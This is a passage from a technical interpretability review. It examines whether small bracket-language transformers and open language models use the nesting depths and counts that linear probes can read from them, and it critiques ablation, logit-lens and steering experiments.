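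They make a similar argument about weight matrices. They prove that setting some weights to zero in a large transformer with random weights is enough, with high probability, to make it closely approximate any given smaller transformer. One can also choose any single matrix in the large network and produce two versions that share that matrix but do different jobs, so someone who inspected only that matrix could not tell which job the network did. The theorem establishes that such pairs exist, not that ordinary training produces them, so it is a weaker reason for caution than the experiments on attention.

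Wen and colleagues did not measure whether a probe could decode depth. Some of their networks had a fixed first layer that made depth available by design, yet the second layer's attention could still vary. Two networks can therefore attend to different symbols even when depth can be read from both.

### Whether a bracket model has one representation

The solutions described so far use different quantities:

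| Solution | Where attention goes | What the network uses |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, with one bracket type | evenly over the string | the sign of depth divided by position |
| Depth matching | the latest opening bracket at the current depth | exact depth, then the stack top |
| Repeated cancelling | the nearest unmatched brackets | a mark showing whether each bracket has a partner |
| Balanced sum | many patterns, including an even spread | exact depth, and a sum that lists the open brackets |

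All four can solve a bracket task, so bracket models need not share one representation. But any network that predicts the next symbol correctly must contain some of the same information. Its output layer computes the legal symbols from the final vector, so that vector must indicate which bracket may close, whether the string may end and, if depth has a cap, whether another bracket may open. In effect, the output layer is already a successful probe for these facts. For a Shuffle language, the vector must indicate whether each counter is zero.

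A network can close brackets and end strings correctly without computing the exact nesting depth, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a particular network computes it.

Suppose a detection method finds no representation of depth in a network that solves the bracket task by cancelling pairs. The method may be right, because the network may never have computed the string's depth. Scoring the method against that depth could then count a correct result as a failure. Testing on several networks trained from different starting points would at least show whether the result depends on the solution one network happened to learn.

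Being able to read depth with a probe also leaves the network's mechanism uncertain. A probe might recover depth fairly well both from a network that averages and from one that uses depth to find the top of the stack, but only the second needs the exact depth. Ablation could damage both networks, because removing the direction the probe found might also remove the sign that the averaging network relies on. A convincing test therefore has to separate exact depth from simpler properties correlated with it, such as its sign.

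## Does a bracket model use the depth that a probe reads?

Two studies from 2026 removed depth directions from small bracket transformers. Sharma and colleagues found that the removal made almost no difference, while Singh found that it ruined nearly every string. Both results are probably right, because the two sets of networks need depth for different purposes and both studies edited the very end of the computation, where one of the tasks no longer requires it.

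### Typed brackets: removing depth changes little

Sharma and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one attention head on Dyck-(20,10). Their main measure was long-distance accuracy, which counts only closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets. The networks scored between 98.2% and 100%. Accuracy was above 99.8% on four harder versions of the task, which had up to 40 bracket types and as many as 18 brackets open at once.

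They then fitted probes to the vectors that leave the second layer. A probe for the stack top was right every time. A probe for depth was less accurate, explaining 44% of the variance in true depth in the base network and 71% to 89% in the harder networks. A probe for distance, meaning how far apart two brackets sit in the tree that the nesting forms, had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true values, and its errors were larger than those from always guessing the average. The depth probe also did worse than guessing the average when it was fitted on strings of up to 64 symbols and tested on strings of at least 128.

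Removing the depth directions from the harder networks did not lower long-distance accuracy, and removing the two main distance directions from the base network had no measurable effect. But when the researchers used attention knockout to block the second layer's attention to the stack top, accuracy in the harder networks fell by 0.967 on average, compared with 0.014 for a random link. With 40 bracket types and a cap of 18, accuracy fell from 0.9986 to about 0.027. Random guessing would score 0.025, so the network seems to have had no other source for the bracket's type.

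Sharma and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the network that type reaches the position of the closing bracket. They changed the type of one opening bracket, kept the cases where the network then predicted the wrong closing bracket, and copied vectors from the original run into the altered one. At the position of the closing bracket, copying a vector from before the second layer's attention never restored the right answer, while copying one from after it always did. They note that the perfect recovery follows from the architecture, because nothing after that attention step brings in information from other positions. The failure of the earlier copies is more informative, because it shows that the first layer had not yet brought the type to that position.

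This experiment cannot test whether the model uses depth, because the two runs differ only in bracket type. The stack-top probe's output changed to match the altered bracket, while the depth probe was equally accurate when compared with either run.

The researchers also tested networks on an English task, choosing a singular or plural verb. Each sentence had one subject and up to three phrases with distracting nouns, as in "the key to the cabinets". Four networks, trained from different random starting points, all scored above 99%. In three of them, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject cut accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to roughly chance. The fourth carried some of the information through its first layer, and its accuracy fell sharply only when the researchers blocked this attention in both layers.

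The English results support the finding about attention, but they are weaker evidence about values that a model represents without using. Sharma and colleagues compared how well probes for the subject's grammatical number and for the number of distracting phrases generalized to new sentences, but did not report the effect of removing either quantity from the network.

### Counters: removing one direction ruins the string

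Singh trained one-layer transformers with four heads on Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4, Shuffle-6 and Shuffle-8. The transformers predicted the set of legal next symbols perfectly on held-out strings.

A linear probe for one counter has a weight vector for each possible depth. Singh used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the direction that captures the largest share of these weight vectors. Singh then removed this direction from the network's final vectors, gradually at first and then completely, and passed the results straight to the output layer.

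Per-position accuracy (the share of positions where the network predicts exactly the right set of symbols) fell slightly, while whole-string accuracy (the share of strings with no errors) fell to near zero. Removing random directions changed neither score. Singh concludes that the stack representation is "causally necessary for model performance".

### Different tasks and different scores

| | Sharma and colleagues | Singh |
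|---|---|---|
| Language | Dyck-(20,10) and harder versions | Shuffle-2 to Shuffle-8 |
| Network | two layers, one head | one layer, four heads |
| What the scored prediction depends on | type of the stack top | whether each counter is zero |
| Score | accuracy on distant closing brackets | whole strings without an error |
| Removing the probe's main directions | almost no effect | near-total collapse |
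| Removing random directions | large drop | no effect |

Singh's output layer has to distinguish zero from nonzero counters, so a depth probe fitted to the same final vector is likely to find something that the layer uses. The output layer of a Dyck network needs depth only to determine whether the string may end or another bracket may open. Long-distance accuracy measures neither, so it could stay the same even if removing depth left the network unable to predict when the string may end.

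The tasks also favour different uses of attention. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories of what transformers can do. One of them, C-RASP, moves information between positions only by counting, which is all that a Shuffle language needs. The paper proves that C-RASP needs programs of exponential size for a retrieval task that ordinary attention solves efficiently. Finding a matching bracket by attending to it is also retrieval, and a model could use depth to find the bracket without using it in any later step.

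The output a network is trained to produce also affects what a probe can find. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained four-layer transformers on the same bracket strings, some to output the type of the stack top and others to output depth. After the third layer, a probe for the stack top scored 0.96 in the networks trained on the stack top but only 0.54 in those trained on depth, where chance was 0.5. At least at this size, a network can track depth without carrying the stack top in a form that a linear probe can read.

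Singh scores whole strings, which makes the contrast between the studies look larger than it is. If a network is right at 90% of positions and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all 50 positions in a string right is 0.9^50, or about 0.005. Sharma and colleagues' drop of 0.014 for a random link would also look large if whole strings were scored, because by the same calculation a network that was right at 98.6% of positions would get only about half of all 50-symbol strings entirely right.

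Errors need not be independent, either. Suppose the edit made a network treat one counter as always above zero. The network would then allow that counter's closing bracket at the end of every string, where all counters are zero. It would get every string wrong even if it were right at most other positions. The collapse shows only that the edit caused at least one error in almost every string, which could happen without the network losing track of depth altogether. The edit still had a real effect, since per-position accuracy also fell and editing random directions did no harm.

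### Depth may have done its work earlier

Singh states that the edit affects only the final vectors and leaves edits in the middle of the network to future work. Sharma and colleagues fitted their probes to the output of the last layer and removed random directions "in the same layer" for comparison, so their edit appears to act there too. By then, the second layer's attention has already found the matching bracket. If the network used depth in that search, removing depth afterwards could not affect the search.

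In Jiang's results, the effect of removing a probe's direction depended strongly on the layer. Jiang retrained Mamba-130M, a small pretrained language model that uses a running state instead of attention, to output bracket depth. A probe after the last layer read depth with 99.0% accuracy, but the model lost less than 1% of its accuracy above chance when the probe's direction was removed. Four layers earlier, the same kind of removal eliminated 46% of it on average. A test at the last layer alone would have suggested that the model did not use depth, even though it had to use depth to output it.

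A check in Sharma and colleagues' appendix points to the same problem. They removed the stack-top direction from the residual stream, and accuracy fell far less than when they blocked attention to the stack top. They take this to mean that the network uses the stack top in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. But the output layer receives only the final vector, so that vector must contain the bracket's type and the output layer must use it. With 20 types, a linear probe can use as many as 19 independent directions, so removing one may not hide the type. If this edit can have such a small effect on a network that must be using the stack top, a similar result for depth is weak evidence that the network doesn't use depth.

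The comparison with random directions is harder to explain. Removing two of the distance probe's directions did not lower the base network's accuracy, but removing two random ones lowered it by 0.197. With eight directions, accuracy fell by 0.015 for the probe's directions and 0.485 for random ones. This is likely because the final vector spreads information about the bracket's type over many of its 64 dimensions. Eight random directions contain, on average, an eighth of any given vector's squared length, so removing them slightly damages the information about every type. The distance probe's directions may largely miss that information.

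The vectors may also hardly vary along those directions, so that removing them changes little. There is some evidence of this for depth, since a depth probe restricted to the ten directions of greatest variation explained only 8% of the variance in depth, compared with 44% for the full vector. Jiang also found that removing a probe's direction sometimes did no more harm than removing a random one. This was true at 10 of 12 layers in Pythia-160M, a small language model retrained to output whether a string so far contained an odd or even number of ones.

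Random directions can therefore do more damage than the probe's even in a sound experiment. The comparison is fair evidence that the output layer does not rely on distance, but it cannot show whether the second layer used distance or depth to find the top of the stack.

Sharma and colleagues made one edit earlier in the network. They applied the second layer's query and key matrices to directions found by a probe, removed the resulting directions, and recomputed attention. Attention to the stack top, normally at least 0.98, fell by 0.778 when they removed eight directions and by 0.890 when they removed 32. They conclude that the probe's directions take part in the search for the matching bracket, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim that the network uses only the stack top.

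The experiment does not settle whether the model uses the depth that the probe reads, because the paper reports no comparison with random directions, and removing random directions did heavy damage elsewhere in the same network. Also, the probe's directions came from vectors at the end of the network, but the second layer computes its queries and keys from vectors one layer earlier, where the same direction may carry different information.

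*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) gives stronger evidence that such networks use depth. The researchers also trained two-layer, one-head transformers on Dyck-(20,10), and scored them on closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners. In the second layer, the direction of the query and key vectors followed depth, while their length followed position. When the researchers clustered the queries and keys, each query cluster was usually closest to a key cluster with the same depth. This resembles the construction by Yao and colleagues that finds the top of the stack by matching depths.

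Friedman and colleagues then reduced the queries and keys to the four directions that captured most of their variation. These directions largely reflect depth and position. The simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training, so the four directions were almost sufficient for those strings. It often departed from the original on unfamiliar patterns, so they were not the whole mechanism. When nesting was deeper than in training, the original network's accuracy dropped to about 75%, and its queries and keys for the new depths were less clearly separated, as expected if it finds brackets by depth.

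Sharma and colleagues' networks may not all work this way. Wen and colleagues found that ordinary training often produces attention that does not single out the stack top. One of Sharma and colleagues' own networks reached similar accuracy with its specialised attention in the first layer, where no earlier attention could have computed depth. But a network that finds the stack top in its second layer must somehow distinguish it from the other opening brackets, and depth is the most obvious way to do so.

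### What an ablation removes

Repeating the ablation between the two layers would be a better test, but removing a probe's direction may leave the quantity in place. Jiang illustrates this with a network that stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y). If a probe reads the first coordinate, removing its direction gives (0, y), and a new probe can recover y from the second coordinate. The network fails if its later layers read the first coordinate and is unaffected if they read the second, but neither result shows what it would do without y.

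In Jiang's bracket transformers trained to output depth, removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy by close to a third, but a newly fitted probe still read depth perfectly. Jiang then removed one direction after another, fitting a new probe each time. Removing 32 directions this way eliminated 83% of the accuracy above chance, while removing 32 random directions eliminated 4%. These networks clearly relied on depth, as they had to in order to output it, and removing a single direction had understated how much.

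Even this procedure did not erase depth completely. After Jiang removed 100 of the 128 dimensions, a new probe still scored 0.31, where chance was 0.09. At that point, removing 100 random directions eliminated 59% of the accuracy above chance, so the comparison was much less useful.

The collapse that Singh reports is therefore evidence that the output layer depends on one direction, not that the edit removed depth from the vector. Singh suggests that the collapse means there are no other encodings that could partly make up for the loss. But the output layer's weights are fixed, so the vector could contain a copy of the depth that the layer doesn't already read, without making the collapse any smaller.

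Singh also compared removing the probe's direction with removing random ones, but did not match the directions for how much the final vectors varied along them. Some of the damage might therefore come from removing a direction with unusually large variation. Jiang chose random directions with nearly the same variation as the probe's and found that removing them did almost no damage. This makes that explanation less likely for Singh's result, although the two studies used different networks and tasks.

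To show that a network does not need depth at a given layer, a researcher would have to erase depth there until new probes read it no better than chance, without lowering the network's accuracy. Jiang tried this kind of erasure on 60 small networks across three tasks. Only one network, a Mamba network that tracked whether a count was odd or even, performed as well as before once probes could no longer read the tracked quantity at the tested layer.

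### What a reading of depth supports

For typed brackets, a probe can read depth from the final vector, so some information about depth is still there. Sharma and colleagues removed directions at that point and found that the choice of a distant closing bracket did not depend much on them. The network could still use depth at another layer, so a detection method that reported that it relies on depth might be wrong only about the layer. These models are therefore not yet a secure example of a value that can be read but is not used.

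Singh's Shuffle-k result supports the claim that the output layer relies on the direction found by the probe. That direction probably helps distinguish a counter at zero from one above zero. The result doesn't show that the network uses exact depth. Depths of 2 and 3 allow the same symbols, so no edit to the final vector could show whether it does from the legal symbols alone.

A better test for typed brackets would change the depth instead of deleting it. After `([{`, the depth is 3 and the correct closing bracket is `}`. A researcher could change the depth in the second layer's query from 3 to 2 and nothing else. If the network finds brackets by depth, it should then attend to `[` and predict `]`. If it still predicted `}`, and new probes decoded a depth of 2 from the query, that would be much stronger evidence that the network does not use depth to find the bracket. Neither study tried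 this, though other researchers have made similar edits to counts in language models.

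## Language models that answer wrongly with the right value inside

Small language models provide many more cases of a right value alongside a wrong output than trained bracket models, which seldom make mistakes. When asked how many times "apple" occurs in a list of ten apples, Llama-3.2-1B answers "8", although a probe can read a number very close to ten from its internal vectors. Three studies from 2026 report this kind of gap in counting. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) reports a related gap in code, where models close the wrong number of parentheses.

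All four studies used open-weight models released no later than early 2025. The results are therefore about how such errors arise and don't show how well today's leading models count.

### Four tasks and their typical errors

Datta and colleagues asked how often a letter occurs in a word, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and took the most probable next token as the answer. They tested 12 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, half of which had received extra training to follow instructions. The 10,000 prompts were split evenly among the correct answers 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%. The models without instruction training scored close to that. Among these, the Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to nearly everything, while the LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly. Most of the instruction-trained models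 alternated between "1" and "2" and scored around 40%.

Venkatesh used lists of one repeated word. When "apple" appeared ten times, separated by spaces, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered "8" and Llama-3.2-3B answered "14", while two larger Qwen models were right. (1B in a model's name means about a billion parameters.) The Llama models repeated the same answer across several list lengths. Llama-3.2-1B answered "3" for lists of up to six words, "8" for seven to 15, and "15" for 20. Llama-3.2-3B was right up to eight words and answered "14" from ten onwards. Venkatesh ran each prompt with ten random seeds, but the models always chose the most probable token, so the ten runs were identical and each result depends on one prompt.

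Ait Hou and colleagues tested a larger and more varied set. They asked seven models how many items a bracketed list contained, using lists of 3 to 15 common words, rare words, foreign words, words in mixed scripts or random strings. With 20 lists for each length and type, this gave 1,300 prompts, the same for every model. They then ran 520 further lists of common words to compare the models' answers with probes:

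| Model | Accuracy | Typical error | True count read when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | odd length, nearby even answer | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | odd length, nearby even answer | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% | overcounts | 86% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 40% | odd length, nearby even answer | 93% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39% | odd length, nearby even answer | 90% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | a few mid-sized numbers | 95% |
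| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | undercounts | 96% |

Qwen 32B shows the odd-even pattern most clearly. In the main test, it was right on all 20 common-word lists of 10 items but on only one of the 20 lists of 11, where it tended to answer "12". It was never right on lists of 15, where it tended to answer "14". Models in the same family do not always share the pattern. The smaller Gemma 2 9B instead gives the same mid-sized number for many of the longer lists.

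Ait Hou and colleagues found that all seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the random strings broke into about four times as many tokens per item. A common explanation for miscounting, that models break words into pieces and lose track of the units, predicts the opposite. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, so the comparison does not rule out every problem with the input.

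A model's wrong answers are evidence of how much its output depends on the count. If a model answers "1" for every word, its answer is almost unrelated to the count. Qwen 32B answers "12" for a list of eleven items, which is close enough that its answer must depend on something that rises with the length of the list. The right count inside such a model might still affect the output, because an imprecise version of it could produce the wrong answer.

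Rai and colleagues studied unfinished lines of code such as `print(str(str(691`, which needs three closing parentheses. Their seven models range from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to models with 7 billion. Each model has a separate token for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so it has to choose the right number in one step. Exact depth therefore matters in a way it does not for a bracket model, which can close one bracket at a time.

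| Model | Three parentheses | Four parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

All seven models were perfect or nearly perfect when the code needed only one or two parentheses. A model could print two parentheses and then a third, which this scoring would count as an error, but Rai and colleagues say that models that start with the wrong token rarely recover. A more serious limit is that every prompt follows the same template. The 150 test prompts for each depth differ only in a three-digit number, so they are close to one prompt repeated 150 times.

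### Where the right value is readable

Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter and tested it on words outside its training data. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers of all the models. They also compared positions in Qwen2.5-3B. Probes for the letters within a single token were more than 90% accurate in the early layers, but accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

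Given this drop, a detection method that reads the count from the word might find information that never reaches the point where the model would use it. The model would then be failing to move the count rather than to express it.

Datta and colleagues report that the count is readable whether the answer is right or wrong, but they give no separate accuracy for wrong answers. Comparing overall accuracies gives the claim some support. If a probe is right on 80% of prompts and the model on 33%, the probe is right where the model is wrong on at least 47% of prompts, which is 70% of the model's errors. The comparison is only rough, because the probes also had to recognise words without the letter, and their accuracy is lower at the position where the model answers.

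Venkatesh used a probe to read the count at the last token of the prompt, using 13 prompts with between 3 and 15 copies of the word. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe explained more than 99% of the variance in the count after every layer. Over this range, that implies a typical error of less than 0.4, so rounding would usually give the right number. With so few prompts, each longer than the last, the probe could be reading prompt length instead of a count.

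In a second test, Llama-3.2-1B correctly counted ten different words, but in the middle and later layers the probe read the length of such lists less precisely than that of lists of one repeated word. At the layers where the two differed most, the average error was 0.29 to 0.52 for different words and 0.09 to 0.25 for repeated ones. The precision with which a linear probe can read the count therefore does not separate this model's right answers from its wrong ones.

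Venkatesh also reports that the two larger Qwen models count ten apples correctly but answer wrongly when a banana replaces one of them. Qwen2.5-3B gives the banana two to four times as much attention as a typical apple in 10 of its 36 layers, yet it still answers "10". Venkatesh considers this the same type of failure as the smaller models' miscounting. The evidence is weaker, however, because the attention shows that the model distinguishes the banana from the apples, not that the model represents the number nine.

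The most direct evidence comes from Ait Hou and colleagues, who scored their probes separately on wrong answers. On these, the probes recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The probes read the last layer at the position where the answer begins, so the true count was already present there, though the output layer may not use it.

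Rai and colleagues applied the logit lens to single attention heads, without training probes, to see how much each head raises the score of each possible token. In CodeLlama-7b, they found one head that gave the right number of parentheses the highest score in nearly every case, while the full model averaged 96%. That head therefore already holds the right value in a form that the output layer can use. But they found the head by comparing all 1,024 heads with the correct answers, which nobody could do for a fact that the model represents but people don't know.

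### What the late layers add

To find out where the right count loses, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers. At each stage they computed

gap = P(the model's final answer) − P(the right answer).

In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap widened by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last layer's MLP block, 9 at the last layer's attention block and 8 at the last layer's MLP block. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, nearly all of the widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP block. Datta and colleagues call these components "negative circuits" and conclude that they actively suppress the right answer.

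That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. The final gap has to be positive because the sample contains only wrong answers. It probably starts near zero because the lens rarely favours digits in early layers. In the models that Venkatesh studied, the lens began to favour digits only about three quarters of the way through or later. The gap therefore has to widen somewhere, probably in the late layers, even if nothing is suppressed.

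The gap also widens when a layer raises the probability of the wrong answer without changing that of the right one. If "1" rises from 30% to 50% while the correct "2" stays at 20%, the gap grows by 20 points. If a model answers "1" to almost everything, late layers that raise "1" regardless of the word would explain the result at least as well as late layers that suppress the right count.

Activation patching gave slightly better support. Datta and colleagues copied the output of one last-layer attention head from a run on the original prompt into a run on an altered prompt. This moved Qwen2.5-3B away from the original prompt's right answer by 10% to 15% of the difference between the runs. However, they selected prompts on which the model already favoured the right count, so this result does not come from the model's errors. They also did not test whether removing any of the late components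 would restore the right answer.

Venkatesh used the logit lens before and after each late MLP block, and attributed the errors to blocks 85% to 93% of the way through the network. In Llama-3.2-1B, the block responsible is in layer 14 of 16. For a list of ten apples, the highest-ranked number is "12" before the block and "8" after it, so a wrong number replaces another wrong number rather than the right one. The right answer is among the top five tokens at this stage, but not first. The same change happens for every tested length from 8 to 15.

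The behavior of Llama-3.2-3B is closer to overwriting, but it involves several blocks. The MLP block in layer 22 makes "14" the leading number, and the next layer's block removes it. The lens then shows "10" until the block in layer 26 puts "14" back in the lead, where it stays. However, "10" also leads for lists of 11 and 12 words, so it is not a reliable count.

Venkatesh infers that the block receives the same input regardless of the list's length. This cannot be literally true, because probes can accurately recover the length from the residual stream at these layers, so the vectors must differ even though the leading number is the same.

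The best lens evidence for overwriting comes from lists of 11, 13 and 15 items. Ait Hou and colleagues supplied the first digit, "1", and compared candidates for the second across the layers of Qwen 14B, Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B. On the errors they sampled, the right digit scored higher than the wrong one in the middle layers of all three models, but lower in the late layers. The wrong digit's average probability at the end was between 77% and 92%, depending on the model.

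### Removing the block that writes the wrong number

If a late block overwrites the right answer, removing it should let that answer through. Venkatesh tested this by setting the block's output to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, Venkatesh also tried replacing the output with its average from prompts that listed different words:

| Words in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
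| Llama-3.2-1B, unchanged | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, block set to zero | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, block set to zero | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, block set to its average | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

In the smaller model, removing the block never corrected an error, and it made the model's one right answer, for eight words, wrong. The block affects the output, but the model had no right answer ready to give once it was removed. Other layers may push the output towards the same wrong numbers, as Venkatesh suggests, or the count may never have reached a form that the output layer could use.

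The larger model normally answers "14" from ten words onwards. With the average, it was right for 8, 9 and 11 words and one too high for 10 and 12. It still made its usual error of answering "14" for 15 words. The lens had shown the same leading number before the block for 10, 11 and 12 words, yet the answers now rose with the length. Later layers must therefore have had access to information about length that the leading number didn't show. The result comes from only six prompts, but it is the study's best evidence that a usable, slightly inaccurate count was present.

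Changes to the prompt had similar effects. Llama-3.2-3B counted ten words correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them, and the block in layer 26 pushed towards the right answer instead of "14". No separator helped Llama-3.2-1B, but it answered correctly when the repeated item was the digit 0 or 1. It answered "9" for a list of ten sevens.

Venkatesh tried five wordings on Llama-3.2-3B. Two produced the right answer, two produced "8", and the original produced "14". In one of the wordings that produced the right answer, the block in layer 26 still pushed towards "14" with about 60% of its original strength, so the push from this block does not by itself determine whether the model makes the error.

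In a larger test, Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of one late MLP block by −0.5, which reverses its effect and halves its size. This edit had corrected six of eight Qwen 32B errors in an earlier trial, and a similar trial on Gemma 27B had suggested a success rate of about 69%. The larger test covered every error that these two models and Qwen 14B had made on the 520 lists at lengths 11, 13 and 15, between 102 and 112 errors per model. To keep chance from inflating the measured success rate, they chose the layer using a random half of the errors, measured its success on the other half, and repeated this 20 times.

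The edit corrected 20% of the errors in Qwen 32B, 25% in Qwen 14B and 5.5% in Gemma 27B. Gemma's rate had been 69% on a handful of selected examples. Such a small selection can be misleading, which is also a reason for caution about results from single prompts.

In Qwen, the edit corrected only 84 answers and broke 182. Varying the strength of the block more gradually raised accuracy on lists of even length from 75.5% to 86.5%, but lowered it on lists of odd length from 65.3% to 58.1%. An edit that let the model output the true count should have improved accuracy on odd lengths without reducing it on even ones. This edit seems mainly to have changed which numbers the model tends to output.

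The contrast with Gemma matters more for testing detection methods. Gemma 27B and Qwen 32B make the same type of error, a probe recovers the true count from both, and the logit lens shows the right digit losing its lead in the late layers of both. From this evidence alone, a researcher would probably have concluded that the two models fail in the same way and that the same repair would work on both. Ait Hou and colleagues also tried to predict where the edit would succeed from how strongly a model's wrong answers cluster on a few numbers. They predicted almost no benefit for Mistral-Small-24B, which they had held out to test this, but the edit corrected 28% of its errors.

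### Strengthening the components that are right

Rai and colleagues strengthened the components that favour the right answer instead of removing whatever produces the wrong one. They first classified the attention heads and MLP neurons. For each prompt, they used the logit lens to compare each component's scores for the four parenthesis tokens. A component counted as correct for that prompt if the right token scored highest.

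A head that always favoured four parentheses would be right on every prompt that needs four but wrong on the rest. Rai and colleagues therefore say that a component implements a "sound mechanism" only if it is at least 70% accurate at more than one of the four depths. They call less reliable mechanisms "faulty". Only 7 of 1,024 heads and 6 of 131,072 neurons met the standard in CodeLlama-7b, and only one of 144 heads and no neurons did in GPT-2 Small.

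Neurons do badly because each one adds a single fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. The sign of the coefficient determines which tokens' scores rise. One neuron in CodeLlama has an average coefficient of −1.04 when the code needs one closing parenthesis, which raises the score of `)`. When the code needs four, the average is 1.29, which raises the score of `))))` but also that of `)))`. Rai and colleagues call this "noisy promotion" and found it throughout the models. Many components raise the scores of the right token and wrong ones together, and the answer depends on the sum of their effects.

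Suppose one reliable head adds 3 to the score of the correct token, `))))`, while four unreliable heads each add 1 to the score of `)))`. The model answers `)))`, which scores 4 against 3. Multiplying the reliable head's output by 1.5 raises its contribution to 4.5, so the model answers correctly without receiving any new information.

The steering method, RASteer, ranks attention heads first by the number of depths they handle, then by a score that rises when a head promotes the right token and falls when it promotes others. It multiplies the outputs of the highest-ranked heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening five heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to 100% on three parentheses, and strengthening ten raised it to nearly 100% on four. With 60 heads, every model was close to 100% at every depth, except GPT-2 Small on four. Strengthening neurons did little, especially in the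 smaller models.

The method also did little damage elsewhere. Rai and colleagues strengthened the top 20 heads in three of the models and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. CodeLlama-7b solved one fewer problem, Pythia-6.9b one more and Llama2-7b nine more. This is much better than rescaling Qwen's late MLP block, which broke more than twice as many answers as it corrected.

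These gains are strong evidence that the models contained enough information to choose the right token, but not that a single component held the answer. GPT-2 Medium reached nearly 100% on four parentheses, although neither of its two sound heads was accurate at that depth. Another head was accurate only at that depth. Simply pushing the model towards four parentheses would have lowered accuracy at the other depths, which stayed nearly perfect, so the strengthened heads must have distinguished the depths in combination. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%.

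The method's failure on GPT-2 Small is harder to explain. The model has as many heads that are accurate on four parentheses as GPT-2 Medium does, and its heads raise right and wrong tokens to a similar degree. Rai and colleagues leave the reason open. They acknowledge that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate the method's benefits. Because the prompts for each depth are almost identical, a head could pick the right token from any feature that differs between the four versions, such as prompt length.

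### How the explanations compare

Late overwriting and competition between components are similar, because layers can only add to the residual stream. A block overwrites an answer by adding enough to outweigh it. Datta and colleagues describe their models as doing "competitive decoding", with right and wrong answers present together. The practical question is what remains after weakening the wrong contribution.

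For parentheses, some heads already raise the score of the right token, so a small boost is enough for it to become the output. In Llama-3.2-1B, "12" had the highest score before the late block changed the answer to "8", and removing the block produced other wrong numbers. A probe can read the count in that model, but little in the network seems to turn it into the right token. "Suppression" doesn't describe either case very well, because the right token only narrowly loses in the first and there was hardly anything to suppress in the second.

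This second situation fits Garcia's explanation that the output layer barely reads the count. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a related finding that six models produced their answers through a late, general channel for numbers, which they also used for copying. A probe could easily read a count outside that channel, yet the count could have little effect on the answer even if no component suppressed it.

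Habits learned in training probably contribute too. On longer lists of common words, Qwen 32B was already 47 percentage points more accurate for even lengths than for odd ones before instruction training, and 77 points more accurate afterwards. In OLMo 32B, the share of wrong answers that gave one particular mid-sized number rose from 7% to 28% over successive stages of training. Ait Hou and colleagues looked for a cause in samples of OLMo's training data but did not find one.

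They also found that telling models to number the items before answering nearly eliminated the errors. Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B were then at least 97% accurate on the lengths tested. The models can evidently count, but this does not show that the instruction got them to output a number they already represented, because a model that writes out a numbered list produces the count as text and only has to copy the last number.

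Ait Hou and colleagues conclude that the same error can have different causes. The different effects of their edit in Qwen and Gemma support this but do not prove it, because the edit changed only one layer at a time. If Gemma's bias toward even numbers came from several layers, as the "14" does in Llama-3.2-3B, changing one might have little effect even if the cause was the same as in Qwen.

None of these explanations involves withholding, which would require a component that responds to the right value and suppresses it. The block in Llama-3.2-1B pushes towards "8" for every list of 8 to 15 words, even when "8" is correct. There is also no evidence that the models use the right count for another purpose. When Ait Hou and colleagues asked Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B how many arguments they would pass to a software tool, the models gave the same nearby even numbers. However, the prompt asked only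 for a number, so it did not test whether a model that reported twelve arguments would then pass the correct eleven.

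## Is the count the model's or the probe's?

A probe is trained on the true counts, so it will use anything in a model's internal vectors that correlates with them. It can therefore return the right number for a list the model never counted. If the model then answers wrongly, the result would look like a representation-output gap, even though the model had no count to output.

### Reading the length of the list

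In Venkatesh's prompts, only the number of apples changes. Suppose the fixed wording takes 30 tokens and each "apple" takes one. With n apples, the last token of the prompt is at position 30 + n, which is 33 for three apples. A probe that recovers this position and subtracts 30 gives the right count every time, but it would also output a count of 470 apples for the last token of a 500-token letter.

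A probe that reads the list itself instead of the last token can still compute the count from position. The apples occupy places 1 to n in the list, so their average place is (n + 1)/2, which is 2 for three apples and 5.5 for ten. Doubling the average and subtracting one gives the count.

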